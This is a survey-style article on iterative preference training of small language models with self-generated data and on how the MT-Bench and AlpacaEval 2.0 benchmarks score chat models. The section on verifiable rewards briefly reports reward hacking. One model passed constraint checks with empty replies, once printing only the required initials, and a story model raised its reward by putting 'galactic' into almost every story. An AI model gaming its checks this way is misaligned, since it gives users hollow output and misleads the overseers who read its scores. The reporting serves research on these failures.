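# Self-generated preference data for iterative fine-tuning of small language models

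## How a model learns from preferences between its own answers

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), given the text before it. Developers first pretrain it on a very large collection of documents, then fine-tune it on a much smaller set of examples so that it follows instructions and answers questions well. In self-generated preference training, the model generates part of that smaller set. It samples several answers to a prompt, a labeller ranks them, the model trains on the ranking, and the updated model samples the next batch of answers.

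Much of this work concerns small language models, which have roughly 0.5 to 14 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The range is not fixed, and the survey *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025) covers models of 1 to 12 billion parameters and occasionally about 20 billion. Small models are cheap to retrain. The experiments in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) ran preference training on models of 7 and 8 billion parameters with four NVIDIA A6000 graphics cards, which a university group can afford.

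### From example answers to preference pairs

Fine-tuning usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to reproduce example answers by raising the probability of each token, given the prompt and the tokens before it. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, give the example of a student who asks how to reply to a professor's email about a late assignment. The SFT example is a polite reply that apologises, explains the delay and names a new deadline. A preference pair uses that reply as the chosen answer and adds a rejected one, which tells the student to say they were busy and leave the professor to deal with it.

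Unlike SFT, preference training gives the model rejected answers to learn to avoid. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) compared the main fine-tuning methods on toy problems and full-scale language models. Methods that lower the probability of bad answers, or that sample fresh answers from the current model, generally beat methods that only raise the probability of good ones. This mattered most when the starting model seldom wrote the best answers. When it already wrote them often, plain supervised training could work well.

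A pair can also remain useful after training the model to imitate its chosen answer has stopped helping. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) gives this as a reason for pairing answers from Qwen3-32B with answers from the much weaker Qwen3-0.6B. On this view, the model learns more from the gap in quality between the two answers than from the quality of either one.

### Why the model writes its own training data

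Cost is the most obvious reason to have models, rather than people, label preference data. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, noted that people's relative judgments are often easier to collect than expert answers. But preference training can use a very large number of judgments. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a family of open models, lists 150,000 pairs for its 7-billion-parameter reasoning model and 260,000 for the instruction-following version. Human annotators did not rank most of these. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) breaks the Olmo 3 data down into 125,000 pairs in which the larger model's answer is preferred by rule, 125,000 judged by a GPT model, and 10,000 multi-turn conversations. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Spread Preference Annotation*, instead started from 2,000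 labelled pairs, 3.3 percent of the UltraFeedback preference dataset, and had a 7-billion-parameter model label its own answers to the remaining prompts.

The other reason is that a fixed dataset becomes outdated. Its answers often come from an older checkpoint or another model family, and the model's own answers grow less like them as training proceeds. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) treats this mismatch as the main limitation of standard preference training. Training the model to prefer one of two answers it would never write does little to improve the answers it does write. The remedy is on-policy data, meaning answers sampled from the model being trained, which is called the "policy" in reinforcement learning. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) also counts answers from a recent checkpoint as on-policy.

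Another advantage of on-policy answers is that they contain the model's own faults. *Ministral 3* (2026), which describes a family of 3, 8 and 14 billion parameter models from the French company Mistral, reports that fresh sampling was particularly important for curing endless generation, in which a model loops without finishing its answer. Mistral automatically marks any looping answer as the loser of its pair. A dataset written by another model might contain no such loops to reject.

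Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, measured how much a model gains from training on its more recent answers. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Meta's 8-billion-parameter chat model, with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a loss that works directly on preference pairs. The runs differed in how many training steps passed before the copy of the model that samples answers received the latest weights. Even the offline run used the model's own answers, all sampled before training began, so the runs differed in the age of the answers but not in which model wrote them. On Math500, a set of maths problems, accuracy rose from 47.4 percent to 53.7 percent in the offline run and to 58.7 percent when the sampling copy was updated at every step. Updating it every 100 steps did as well, at 58.9 percent.

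The gap was wider for open-ended chat. The length-adjusted win rate, the percentage of comparisons with a fixed opponent that a judge model decides in the trained model's favour, rose from 27.3 to 53.2 with offline training and to 83.1 when the model generated new answers at every step. Generating new answers every ten steps gave 81.6, but training was too unstable with an interval of 100 steps. Answers therefore need to be recent but not new at every step, which makes it practical to work in rounds.

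The benefit does depend on the model. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, trained three models either on their own fresh answers or on the ready-made answers in UltraFeedback. One reward model, PairRM, labelled both kinds, so that only the origin of the answers differed. The length-controlled win rates after one round were these:

| Model | Before training | After ready-made answers | After its own answers |
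|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 24.6 | 27.7 | 34.0 |
| Zephyr-7B (SFT version) | 8.1 | 20.8 | 13.7 |
| Phi-2 (2.7 billion) | 5.8 | 6.0 | 4.2 |

The result for Zephyr reversed in the second round. After a first round on ready-made answers, it scored 33.3 with a second round on its own answers, compared with 23.8 with another round on ready-made ones. Sun and colleagues infer that a model needs the variety of outside answers early in preference training, and that its own samples become more useful later. That would explain why Llama, which had already been through Meta's preference training, gained from its own answers right away. The smallest model did worst, but the experiment cannot show that size was the cause, because that model's earlier training also differed from the others' and its scores changed by less than two points.

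### Which parts the model generates

A preference pair consists of a prompt, two answers and a label marking the better answer, and the model in training can supply any of them. Most methods take the prompts from an existing collection and have the model write the answers, so they differ most in how they produce the label. *Some things are more CRINGE than others* (Xu, Lee and colleagues, 2023) used a separate reward model, a network trained to predict human preferences. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) prompted the model to grade its own answers. Kim and colleagues derived the label from the probabilities the model assigns to each answer.

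| Method | Who writes the answers | Who labels them | Where the prompts come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Olmo 3* | Other models | A fixed rule or a GPT judge | Existing collection |
| Xu and colleagues | Model in training | Fixed external reward model | Existing collection |
| *Ministral 3* | Model in training | Separate model that compares two answers | Existing collection |
| Lanchantin and colleagues, maths | Model in training | Program that checks the final result | Existing collection |
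| Kim and colleagues | Model in training | Model in training, through its probabilities | Existing collection |
| Yuan and colleagues | Model in training | Model in training, through self-grading | A fixed 70-billion-parameter chat model |

Even the last of these methods is less self-sufficient than its name suggests. Yuan and colleagues began with several thousand human-made examples and let the trained model write its own prompts only in a side experiment. *IPO* (2025) notes that many other methods that emphasise self-guidance also draw on supervised data or an outside reward signal. One practical reason to keep some outside help is that purely self-driven signals are often unstable and prone to drift, according to *Positive-Unlabeled Reinforcement Learning Distillation for On-Premise Small Models* (2026). However, the paper adds that a stronger model is an expensive labeller because it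 has to score every candidate separately.

### One round, step by step

Whatever the labeller, the cycle has the same form:

1. Take a set of prompts.
2. Sample several answers to each prompt from the current model, with enough randomness for the answers to differ.
3. Have the labeller score or compare the answers.
4. Make a pair for each prompt, commonly with the highest-scoring answer as chosen and the lowest-scoring as rejected. Drop the prompt if the scores tie.
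5. Freeze a copy of a model as the reference, and train the current model on the pairs with the DPO loss.
6. Return to step 1 with the updated model and, usually, new prompts.

In fully online training, each cycle is a single training step. *Ministral 3* does this, sampling two answers per prompt and ranking them during training. In a longer round, the model samples thousands of answers before training starts, so the labeller can work through the whole batch first.

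Xu and colleagues at Meta introduced the longer cycle in December 2023 under the name Iterative DPO. They were mainly proposing a different loss, the Pairwise Cringe Loss, and extended DPO in the same way for comparison. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on 10,000 example answers, then trained it on 10,000 human preference pairs, which counted as the first round. For the second round, the resulting model wrote four answers to each of 20,000 new prompts. A fixed reward model trained on human preferences scored the answers, and the best and worst answers to each prompt became a pair. They then restarted training from the SFT model, using the human pairs and the new pairs together.

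The win rate against an older OpenAI model, Davinci-003, rose from 50.2 percent after the first round to 53.6 percent after the second, averaged over three training runs. With the Pairwise Cringe Loss, it rose from 52.0 to 54.7 percent. These gains are modest, and the second round had more data than the first, so the comparison does not show whether they came from renewing the answers or from adding pairs.

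*Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (2024) raised the accuracy of Llama-2-70b-chat on reasoning problems from 55.6 to 81.6 percent over several rounds. Extra pairs alone did not account for the gain, and updating the model between rounds also mattered. However, Llama-2-70b-chat is much larger than a small model, and reasoning problems with known answers give cleaner labels than chat does.

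### The DPO loss

The derivation of DPO starts from a statistical model of choice. The Bradley-Terry model assumes that every answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a reward $r(x,y)$, a single number for its quality, and that the probability of a labeller preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

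When two answers have equal rewards, each has a 0.5 probability of being preferred. An answer whose reward is higher by 1 has a probability of 0.73. Zeng and colleagues derive the Bradley-Terry formula by assuming that the labeller perceives each reward with independent random noise from a standard Gumbel distribution, then picks the answer that looks better. The formula therefore allows for a labeller who sometimes picks the worse answer. But it assumes one consistent underlying order, so it cannot represent a labeller who prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

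Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method that DPO simplifies, uses this formula to fit a reward model to labelled pairs. It then looks for the policy $\pi$ that earns the most reward without moving too far from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the SFT model:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

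The second term is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the answers that the trained model writes. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities to answers, and $\beta$ sets the weight of this penalty. Rafailov and colleagues explain that the penalty keeps the trained model close to the kinds of answers that the reward model scores accurately and stops its output from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

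This problem has an exact solution. The best policy takes the reference model's probabilities and multiplies each by an exponential of the reward:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \cdot \frac{e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

Here $Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Computing it would mean summing over every possible answer, which is not feasible, so the formula is of little direct use. Rafailov and colleagues turned it around and solved for the reward:

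$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\Big[\log \pi^*(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + \log Z(x)\Big]$$

The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards, and both answers in a pair share the same prompt. The $Z(x)$ terms therefore cancel. What remains is a preference probability that contains nothing but the two models. Now put the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, in place of the ideal policy, and write $\rho(y)$ for the log-probability ratio of an answer, $\log\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x) / \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$. Maximising the probability of the observed labels then gives the DPO loss for a pair with chosen answer $y_w$ and rejected answer $y_l$:

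$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[\rho(y_w) - \rho(y_l)\big]\Big)$$

For example, if $\beta = 0.1$ and the log-probability ratio is +2 for the chosen answer and −1 for the rejected one, the trained model makes the chosen answer about 7.4 times as probable as the reference does, and the rejected answer about 0.37 times as probable. The margin inside the brackets is 0.1 × (2 − (−1)) = 0.3. The predicted probability that the labeller prefers the chosen answer is σ(0.3) = 0.574, and the loss is −ln σ(0.3) = 0.554. Before the first update, the trained model and the reference are identical, so both log-probability ratios are zero and the loss is 0.693.

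Each gradient step raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, with a weight that is larger the more wrongly the model orders the pair. In the example the weight is σ(−0.3) = 0.426, down from 0.5 at the start, and at a margin of 3 it would be under 0.05. If the labeller had wrongly reversed the two answers, the margin would be −0.3 and the loss 0.854, and training would push harder in the wrong direction. *Ministral 3* reduces this effect by replacing the all-or-nothing label with the labeller's estimated probability that each answer is the better one.

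The loss depends only on the difference between the ratios, so values of −1 and −4 would give the same loss as +2 and −1, even though with the first pair the chosen answer has become less probable than it was. *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* reports that chosen answers did become less probable under plain DPO, and adds a term that rewards the chosen answer directly, as SFT does. Lanchantin and colleagues tried the same term on their 8-billion-parameter model and saw no benefit, which they attribute to the chosen answers not having lost much probability without it.

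### What passes to the next round

The updated model always writes the next set of answers, but developers must choose which model each round of training starts from and which serves as the reference. Xu and colleagues started each round from the SFT model, so improvements carried over only through the data. Kim and colleagues continued from the previous round's model and used a frozen copy of it as the new reference, as did *Preference Optimization for Reasoning with Pseudo Feedback* (2024). *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) tests both designs with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, using the model each round started from as the reference.

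Training software can set the reference model without the user noticing. *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026) describes a common set of training tools that freezes a copy of the starting checkpoint as the reference when the user doesn't name one. Anyone who starts each round from the model produced in the previous round therefore gets a moving reference by default.

If the reference model is updated each round, the KL penalty limits only how far the model moves within that round, and nothing in the loss pulls it back towards the original SFT model. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) warns that if bad labels distort the model in one round, the distorted model becomes the reference for the next. But when Lanchantin and colleagues kept the reference fixed during online training on maths, answer length collapsed and accuracy fell. Updating the reference along with the sampling model lowered the risk of this.

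### Preferences and verifiable rewards

For some tasks, a program can judge answers in place of a labeller. It can compare the result of a maths problem with the known answer or run tests on a piece of code, which gives a verifiable reward. Developers usually combine this reward with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples a group of answers, compares each one's reward with the group average, and makes the above-average answers more probable and the others less probable. The same checks can also label preference pairs. Lanchantin and colleagues drew the chosen answer from the correct ones and the rejected answer from the incorrect ones, skipping problems where the answers were all right or all wrong. Online DPO on these pairs reached 58.7 percent on Math500 and GRPO reached 58.1 percent, a difference within measurement error. At least in this setting, the choice of loss mattered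 far less than how recent the version of the model that generated the answers was.

The source of the reward does matter, because skill carried over poorly between chat and maths. In the same experiments, training on chat prompts alone cut accuracy on Math500 from 47.4 to 35.0 percent. Training on maths alone raised the score on Arena-Hard, a chat benchmark, from 27.8 to 34.9, while training on chat raised it to 50.4. A checker doesn't guarantee useful answers either. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026) reports that developers first tried DPO to make a model obey formal constraints in its instructions, but the answers became about one and a half times as long and compliance didn't improve. The developers then switched to verifiable rewards, and the model learned to pass the checks with short, uninformative replies, in one case printing only the required initials.

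By late 2026 verifiable rewards had become the standard training signal for maths and code (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, 2026). The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) notes that every training prompt allowed a programmatic check, so the developers needed no reward model whose errors might swamp the signal. The method also works for very small models. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026), a model of 0.8 billion parameters, trained on a single four-GPU machine, went from 9 percent exact answers to 35 percent in the best run. Preference training is still used for open-ended writing and conversation, often alongside verifiable rewards in the same model. *Ministral 3* trains its reasoning models with GRPO and then applies online DPO to their own answers to improve conversation,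 while *Olmo 3* applies DPO before the verifiable rewards and uses pairs that other models wrote. The labeller is still the weak point of preference training. When Baldo and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter model to write stories with a preference reward model as the only guide, its reward kept rising while its score on an outside benchmark of writing quality fell, and by the end almost every story contained the word "galactic".

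## What MT-Bench and AlpacaEval 2.0 measure

Open-ended chat has no answer key, so papers on self-generated preference data usually report results on MT-Bench and AlpacaEval 2.0, which use a strong language model as a judge. In MT-Bench, the judge grades each answer separately from 1 to 10. In AlpacaEval 2.0, it compares each answer with one from a fixed baseline model, which gives a win rate.

| | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
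|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 80 questions with two turns each | 805 single instructions |
| What the judge reads | One model's answer | The model's answer and the opponent's |
| Original judge | GPT-4 | GPT-4 Turbo |
| Opponent | None | GPT-4 Turbo |
| Score | Average grade, from 1 to 10 | Average probability of preference, from 0 to 100 percent |

### MT-Bench

In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) wanted a test that could distinguish a chat model from the pretrained model it was built on, which the usual benchmarks of the time did poorly. Their example compares the pretrained LLaMA-13B with Vicuna-13B, the same model fine-tuned on conversations. Both gave the correct answer that the money supply grows when the US central bank buys bonds. When the user asked for three examples of how this affects daily life, LLaMA kept repeating that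 the money supply increases, while Vicuna explained the effects on interest rates, prices and jobs.

MT-Bench has 80 handwritten questions, ten in each of eight categories: writing, roleplay, extraction, reasoning, maths, coding, science and technology, and the humanities and social sciences. Every question has a follow-up. For example, after writing a travel blog post about Hawaii, the model has to rewrite it so that every sentence starts with the letter A.

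One of MT-Bench's maths questions defines $f(x) = 4x^3 - 9x - 14$ and asks for $f(2)$, which is 32 − 18 − 14 = 0. The follow-up asks for an $x$ at which $f(x) = 0$. The only real solution is $x = 2$, which a model that answered the first question correctly already has. GPT-4 grades each turn separately. For the second turn, its prompt contains the whole conversation and a reference answer to both questions. GPT-4 is instructed to focus on the second answer, compare it with the reference, correct any mistakes and end with a rating from 1 to 10 in a fixed, machine-readable format.

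GPT-4 writes the reference answer itself before it sees the model's attempt, because Zheng and colleagues found that seeing a wrong answer could mislead it even about problems it was able to solve. In 20 trials on maths questions, GPT-4 accepted an incorrect answer 14 times without a reference and 3 times with one.

The Hawaii question has no reference answer. For questions like this, GPT-4 is prompted to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, then give a short explanation followed by a rating. The prompt doesn't specify how to weigh these qualities or what separates a 6 from an 8. The final score is the average of all 160 grades, so a low grade in roleplay lowers it as much as the same grade in coding.

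An early result gives some idea of what this average rewards. Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on conversations and compared its MT-Bench score with its accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge:

| Model | MT-Bench | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B, no fine-tuning | 2.74 | 35.2 |
| Fine-tuned on about 3,000 selected conversations | 5.95 | 37.3 |
| Fine-tuned on the full collection, about 77 times as much text | 6.00 | 47.1 |

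"Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena" found that fine-tuning on a few thousand good conversations produced nearly all of the full dataset's gain on MT-Bench but only a small part of its gain on MMLU. It concluded that a small set of this kind quickly teaches a model a style that GPT-4 prefers. Preference training could raise the MT-Bench score in the same way, without adding to the model's knowledge.

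### AlpacaEval 2.0

The 805 instructions in AlpacaEval represent what people typed into the web demo of Alpaca, an early instruction-following model from Stanford. The model under test answers each one once, with no follow-up. As Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) explain in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, a judge based on GPT-4 Turbo then reads this answer alongside the opponent's, in random order, and outputs the probability that the tested model's answer is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities:

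$$\text{winrate}(m,b) = 100 \cdot \frac{1}{805}\sum_{x} f(z_m, z_b, x)$$

Here $z_m$ is the model's answer to instruction $x$, $z_b$ is the answer of its opponent (the "baseline"), and $f$ is the judge's probability that the model's answer is better. If the judge gave probabilities of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2 on three instructions, the win rate would be 50 percent, although only one of the probabilities is above 0.5. A win rate of 50 percent therefore means that the model matches its opponent on average. If the two models changed places, a win rate of 30 percent would become 70 percent.

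The score depends on the opponent model, which in AlpacaEval 2.0 is the GPT-4 Turbo preview of November 2023. The first version of the benchmark used the much weaker Davinci-003, according to Tatsu Lab's original *AlpacaEval Leaderboard* page. Xu and colleagues also measured Iterative DPO against Davinci-003, so their win rates are not comparable with the later ones from Sun and colleagues.

### The length-controlled win rate

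Because judges tend to favour longer answers, a model can raise its win rate by writing more. Dubois and colleagues therefore asked what the win rate would be if the model's answers were as long as the opponent's. They estimate it with a logistic regression, which predicts the judge's preference from three terms:

$$q = \text{logistic}\Big(\underbrace{\theta_m - \theta_b}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{\phi_{m,b}\tanh\Big(\tfrac{\text{len}(z_m)-\text{len}(z_b)}{\text{std}(\text{len}(z_m)-\text{len}(z_b))}\Big)}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{(\psi_m-\psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{instruction}}\Big)$$

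The logistic function is the same $\sigma$ as in the DPO loss, and turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1.

- The model term is the tested model's general advantage over the opponent, the same for every instruction. It is negative if the model is worse.
- The length term starts from the difference in length between the two answers, divided by the standard deviation of that difference. The tanh function flattens out towards 1 and −1, so each further increase in length matters less. The coefficient $\phi_{m,b}$ sets how much the judge's verdicts on this model depend on length.
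- The instruction term allows for the fact that some instructions suit the opponent better than others. Each instruction has a difficulty value $\gamma_x$, and $\psi_m-\psi_b$ sets how strongly this particular model's chances vary with it.

To get the length-controlled (LC) win rate, the software sets the length difference to zero. Since tanh(0) = 0, the length term disappears, and the software averages what is left over all instructions:

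$$\text{winrate}^{\text{LC}}(m,b) = 100 \cdot \frac{1}{805}\sum_x \text{logistic}\big(\theta_m-\theta_b + (\psi_m-\psi_b)\gamma_x\big)$$

For example, suppose the model term is −1.0, the length coefficient is 0.8, the instruction term is zero, and the answer is one standard deviation longer than the opponent's. Since tanh(1) is about 0.76, the length term is 0.8 × 0.76 = 0.61. The sum is −0.39, which gives a predicted probability of winning of about 40 percent. Without the length term, the sum is −1.0 and the probability is about 27 percent, so length accounted for 13 percentage points. An answer three standard deviations longer would have reached only 45 percent, because tanh(3) is already close to 1. If the answer were instead one standard deviation shorter, the predicted probability would be 17 percent, and removing the length term would raise it to 27 percent.

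The LC win rate is a prediction, from a fitted curve, of what the win rate would be if the answers were the same length. The judge is given the answers at their original lengths. The adjustment can be large. On the March 2024 leaderboard, GPT-4-0613 averaged 1,140 characters per answer and had a raw win rate of 15.8 percent, while a Mistral model that Snorkel trained with DPO averaged 2,616 characters and had a raw win rate of 34.9 percent. Their LC win rates were 30.2 and 30.0 percent.

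Fitting takes two stages. First, a joint regression on all leaderboard models estimates the difficulty values $\gamma_x$, which then stay fixed. The software then estimates the other coefficients separately for each model, so adding a new model doesn't change other models' scores. A weak penalty keeps $\phi_{m,b}$ from growing too large. Without it, a developer could cut a model's worst answers down to a few characters, and the regression would attribute their losses to their short length and discount them. The penalty limits this trick but doesn't eliminate it, and developers can still change the LC score by making answers longer or shorter.

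### Agreement with Chatbot Arena

Dubois and colleagues checked the scores against Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer, and which rates the models from these votes. Across 38 models, the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and the Arena was 0.94 with the raw win rate and 0.98 with the LC version, where 1 means an identical order. The LC version also agreed with the Arena better than MT-Bench did. With so few models, however, neither difference quite reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.07 against the raw win rate and 0.06 against MT-Bench).

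The correlation of 0.98 comes from a leaderboard that ran from models winning about 2 percent of comparisons up to GPT-4 Turbo at 50 percent. It is easier to rank models that far apart than to tell whether a second round of training improved one 8-billion-parameter model by two points, so the correlation is less reassuring for work on iterative training. Dubois and colleagues also call the Arena itself only a silver standard, because its voters may notice surface features more readily than factual errors.

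The figure also applies only to the default setup, with GPT-4 Turbo as both judge and opponent. Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026), who used a different judge and different opponents, point this out in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*. Researchers who change either one can still report an LC win rate, since the regression works with any set of verdicts, but they need new evidence that the resulting ranking agrees with human rankings.

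### What neither benchmark tests

The MT-Bench prompt lists factual accuracy among the qualities to judge, but GPT-4 can check it only against its own knowledge, except on questions that come with reference answers. AlpacaEval provides no reference answers. In both benchmarks, an answer that confidently states a made-up claim can score well if the judge doesn't recognise the claim as false.

Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their work largely neglects safety, and neither set of prompts probes systematically for harmful answers. Neither benchmark tests long conversations, since MT-Bench ends after the second turn and AlpacaEval after the first. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *SP2DPO*, list further gaps in AlpacaEval 2.0, including strict obedience to constraints, tool use, accuracy in specialist fields, and calibration (whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right).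 The AlpacaEval instructions are also fairly simple and all in English.

An average can hide weaknesses even in the areas a benchmark covers. In the MT-Bench comparisons of 2023, Vicuna-13B had a win rate of 47 percent on science and technology questions and 18 percent on maths. AlpacaEval could miss such a weakness altogether. In experiments by Lanchantin and colleagues, training on chat alone raised the win rate but lowered accuracy in maths. Readers cannot detect such a loss from papers that report only chat scores.

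### Sampling error

A different set of 805 instructions would have produced a slightly different win rate. If every verdict is simply a win or a loss, the standard error of a win rate $p$ on $n$ prompts is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p\,(1-p)}{n}}$$

With $p = 0.2$ and $n = 805$, the standard error is about 1.4 percentage points, so a 95 percent confidence interval runs from roughly 17 to 23 percent. At a win rate of 50 percent, the standard error is about 1.8 points. In one evaluation by Tsai and colleagues, the trained model won 388 comparisons, lost 416 and tied one. They report a standard error of 1.76 points, which matches the formula, and conclude that the model was indistinguishable from its opponent. When the judge outputs probabilities between 0 and 1 instead of clear verdicts, the scores vary less, so the standard error is somewhat smaller.

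The difference between two models' win rates includes the error in each. For two win rates near 20 percent, the standard error of the difference is about 2 points if the two evaluations are independent. They usually aren't, because both models answer the same instructions. A paired analysis, which compares the models instruction by instruction, accounts for this and often gives a smaller standard error. Tsai and colleagues did not run one, and they treat gaps of a few points between their models as only suggestive.

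MT-Bench has far fewer questions. If question scores have a standard deviation of 2.5 points, an assumed but plausible value on a ten-point scale, the standard error of the average is 2.5/√80, or about 0.28 points. The calculation uses the 80 questions rather than the 160 grades because the two turns of a question are related, and a model that fails the first will often fail the second.

An error of that size is larger than many of the differences that papers report. In *Autoregressive Direct Preference Optimization*, Oi, Ukai and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3-8B-Instruct write several answers to each prompt, labelled them with the reward model PairRM, and compared ways of training on the resulting pairs. These included SimPO, a version of DPO without a reference model, and their own ADPO, which applies the preference loss to successive pieces of an answer instead of the whole. Arena-Hard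 is another chat benchmark with a judge model.

| Training | AlpacaEval 2.0, LC | AlpacaEval 2.0, raw | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 26.0 | 25.3 | 22.3 | 6.9 |
| DPO | 40.3 | 37.9 | 32.6 | 7.0 |
| SimPO | 44.7 | 40.5 | 33.8 | 7.0 |
| ADPO | 45.8 | 41.1 | 34.4 | 7.1 |

The LC win rate rises by almost 20 points from top to bottom, while the MT-Bench score changes by 0.2, less than the estimated error of a single score. Zheng and colleagues warned that grading answers one at a time might miss subtle differences that a direct comparison would reveal. On AlpacaEval, the gain from SFT to DPO is far too large to be sampling error, but the 1.1-point gap between SimPO and ADPO could be.

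Small gaps are even harder to interpret when researchers use the benchmark to choose between versions of their method. He et al. gave each preference pair its own value of $\beta$ in the DPO loss, based on ratings from larger models. They report improvements over ordinary DPO on two of four small models, from 41.08 to 42.15 LC for Gemma-3-4B and from 7.45 to 7.55 for Qwen3-4B. Both gains are within sampling error. The new method's score was also the best among $\beta$ schedules from three rating models and three versions of the rating prompt, while ordinary DPO's was the best of three values of $\beta$. Picking the highest of many noisy scores tends to inflate the result, especially when there are more candidates.

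The AlpacaEval software also prints a standard error for the LC win rate, which is easy to misread. In the evaluations of Tsai and colleagues, it never exceeded 0.26 points, while the standard error of the raw win rate reached 1.9. They explain that the smaller figure is an error of the regression fit, not a sampling error, and they do not use it to compare models. The regression replaces the 805 verdicts with a smooth curve, and the LC win rate is an average of points on that curve. Its standard error therefore describes uncertainty within the fitted model, but not how much the score would change with another set of instructions.

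An error of 0.26 for the LC win rate is suspiciously small. The raw and LC win rates come from the same 805 verdicts, and reducing the raw error from 1.9 to 0.26 would take about 50 times as many instructions, or roughly 43,000. Adjusting for length and difficulty can remove some noise, but not that much. A better estimate of the error would come from repeatedly resampling the 805 instructions with replacement, refitting the regression each time, and measuring how much the LC win rate varies.

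None of these errors includes the variation between training runs. Tsai and colleagues trained each configuration once, so they could not measure it. In their experiments, switching between two learning rates changed the win rate by 5 to 10 points, several times the sampling error.

### How papers use the benchmarks in 2026

New work on small models still uses both benchmarks, but papers that name them don't always follow the same procedure. Oi and colleagues followed the official protocols, and He and colleagues used the official AlpacaEval 2.0 pipeline with its default judge. Tsai and colleagues, who published in 2026 but ran their experiments in 2024, kept the instructions and the LC regression but used GPT-4o as the judge. They ran every comparison twice, once against GPT-4o and once against the older GPT-4-0613.

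In *PLC-DPO*, Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026) used little from either benchmark beyond its prompts. They compared their model with a version of the same model trained with ordinary DPO, and usually judged the answers with Skywork-Reward-V2, a reward model with 8 billion parameters. Their MT-Bench result is a win rate, so the 59.4 they report for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model can't be converted to the original scale of 1 to 10. With only 80 questions, a win rate near 50 percent has a standard error of about 5.6 points if each question counts as one verdict. As a check, they had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge 200 of the AlpacaEval answers. Their Qwen model won 56.8 percent of the time with this judge, compared with 61.4 percent with the reward model on the full set.

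The choice of opponent alone can change a score by more than training does. Two of these papers tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct before any further training:

| Evaluation | Judge | Opponent | Raw win rate | LC win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | 32.2 | 30.7 |
| Tsai and colleagues | GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 35.5 | 31.7 |
| Tsai and colleagues | GPT-4o | GPT-4-0613 | 62.2 | 49.6 |

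Replacing GPT-4o with GPT-4-0613 as the opponent adds 18 points to an unchanged model's LC win rate, more than the 13.6 points that three rounds of preference training added against GPT-4o. The similar results in the first two rows don't show that their protocols are interchangeable, because both the judge and the opponent differ and their effects may cancel out for this model.

Scores also depend on the judge, even when the opponent stays the same. Dubois and colleagues had three models judge GPT-4-0613 against the usual GPT-4 Turbo opponent. Its win rate was 30.2 percent with GPT-4 Turbo as judge, 20.5 with Claude 3 Opus and 34.3 with Mistral Large. The five models they compared came out in the same order under each judge, so changing the judge may preserve a ranking but make the numbers useless for comparison across papers. MT-Bench scores probably vary more with the judge, because they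 are grades for single answers, which Zheng and colleagues expected to shift more than pairwise verdicts. They also cautioned that later versions of GPT-4 might not reproduce their examples, so a paper that reports an MT-Bench score and names the judge only as "GPT-4" leaves out the version, which can affect the score.

The original judge models are now old. Tatsu Lab recommends a GPT-4 Turbo judge as the default for AlpacaEval 2.0 on its *alpaca eval* software page, and Tsai and colleagues note that even GPT-4o is no longer a frontier judge. A newer judge may assess answers better, but keeping the old one lets researchers compare new scores with earlier results. Comparisons are most reliable between models that the same researchers evaluated with the same judge, opponent and generation settings.

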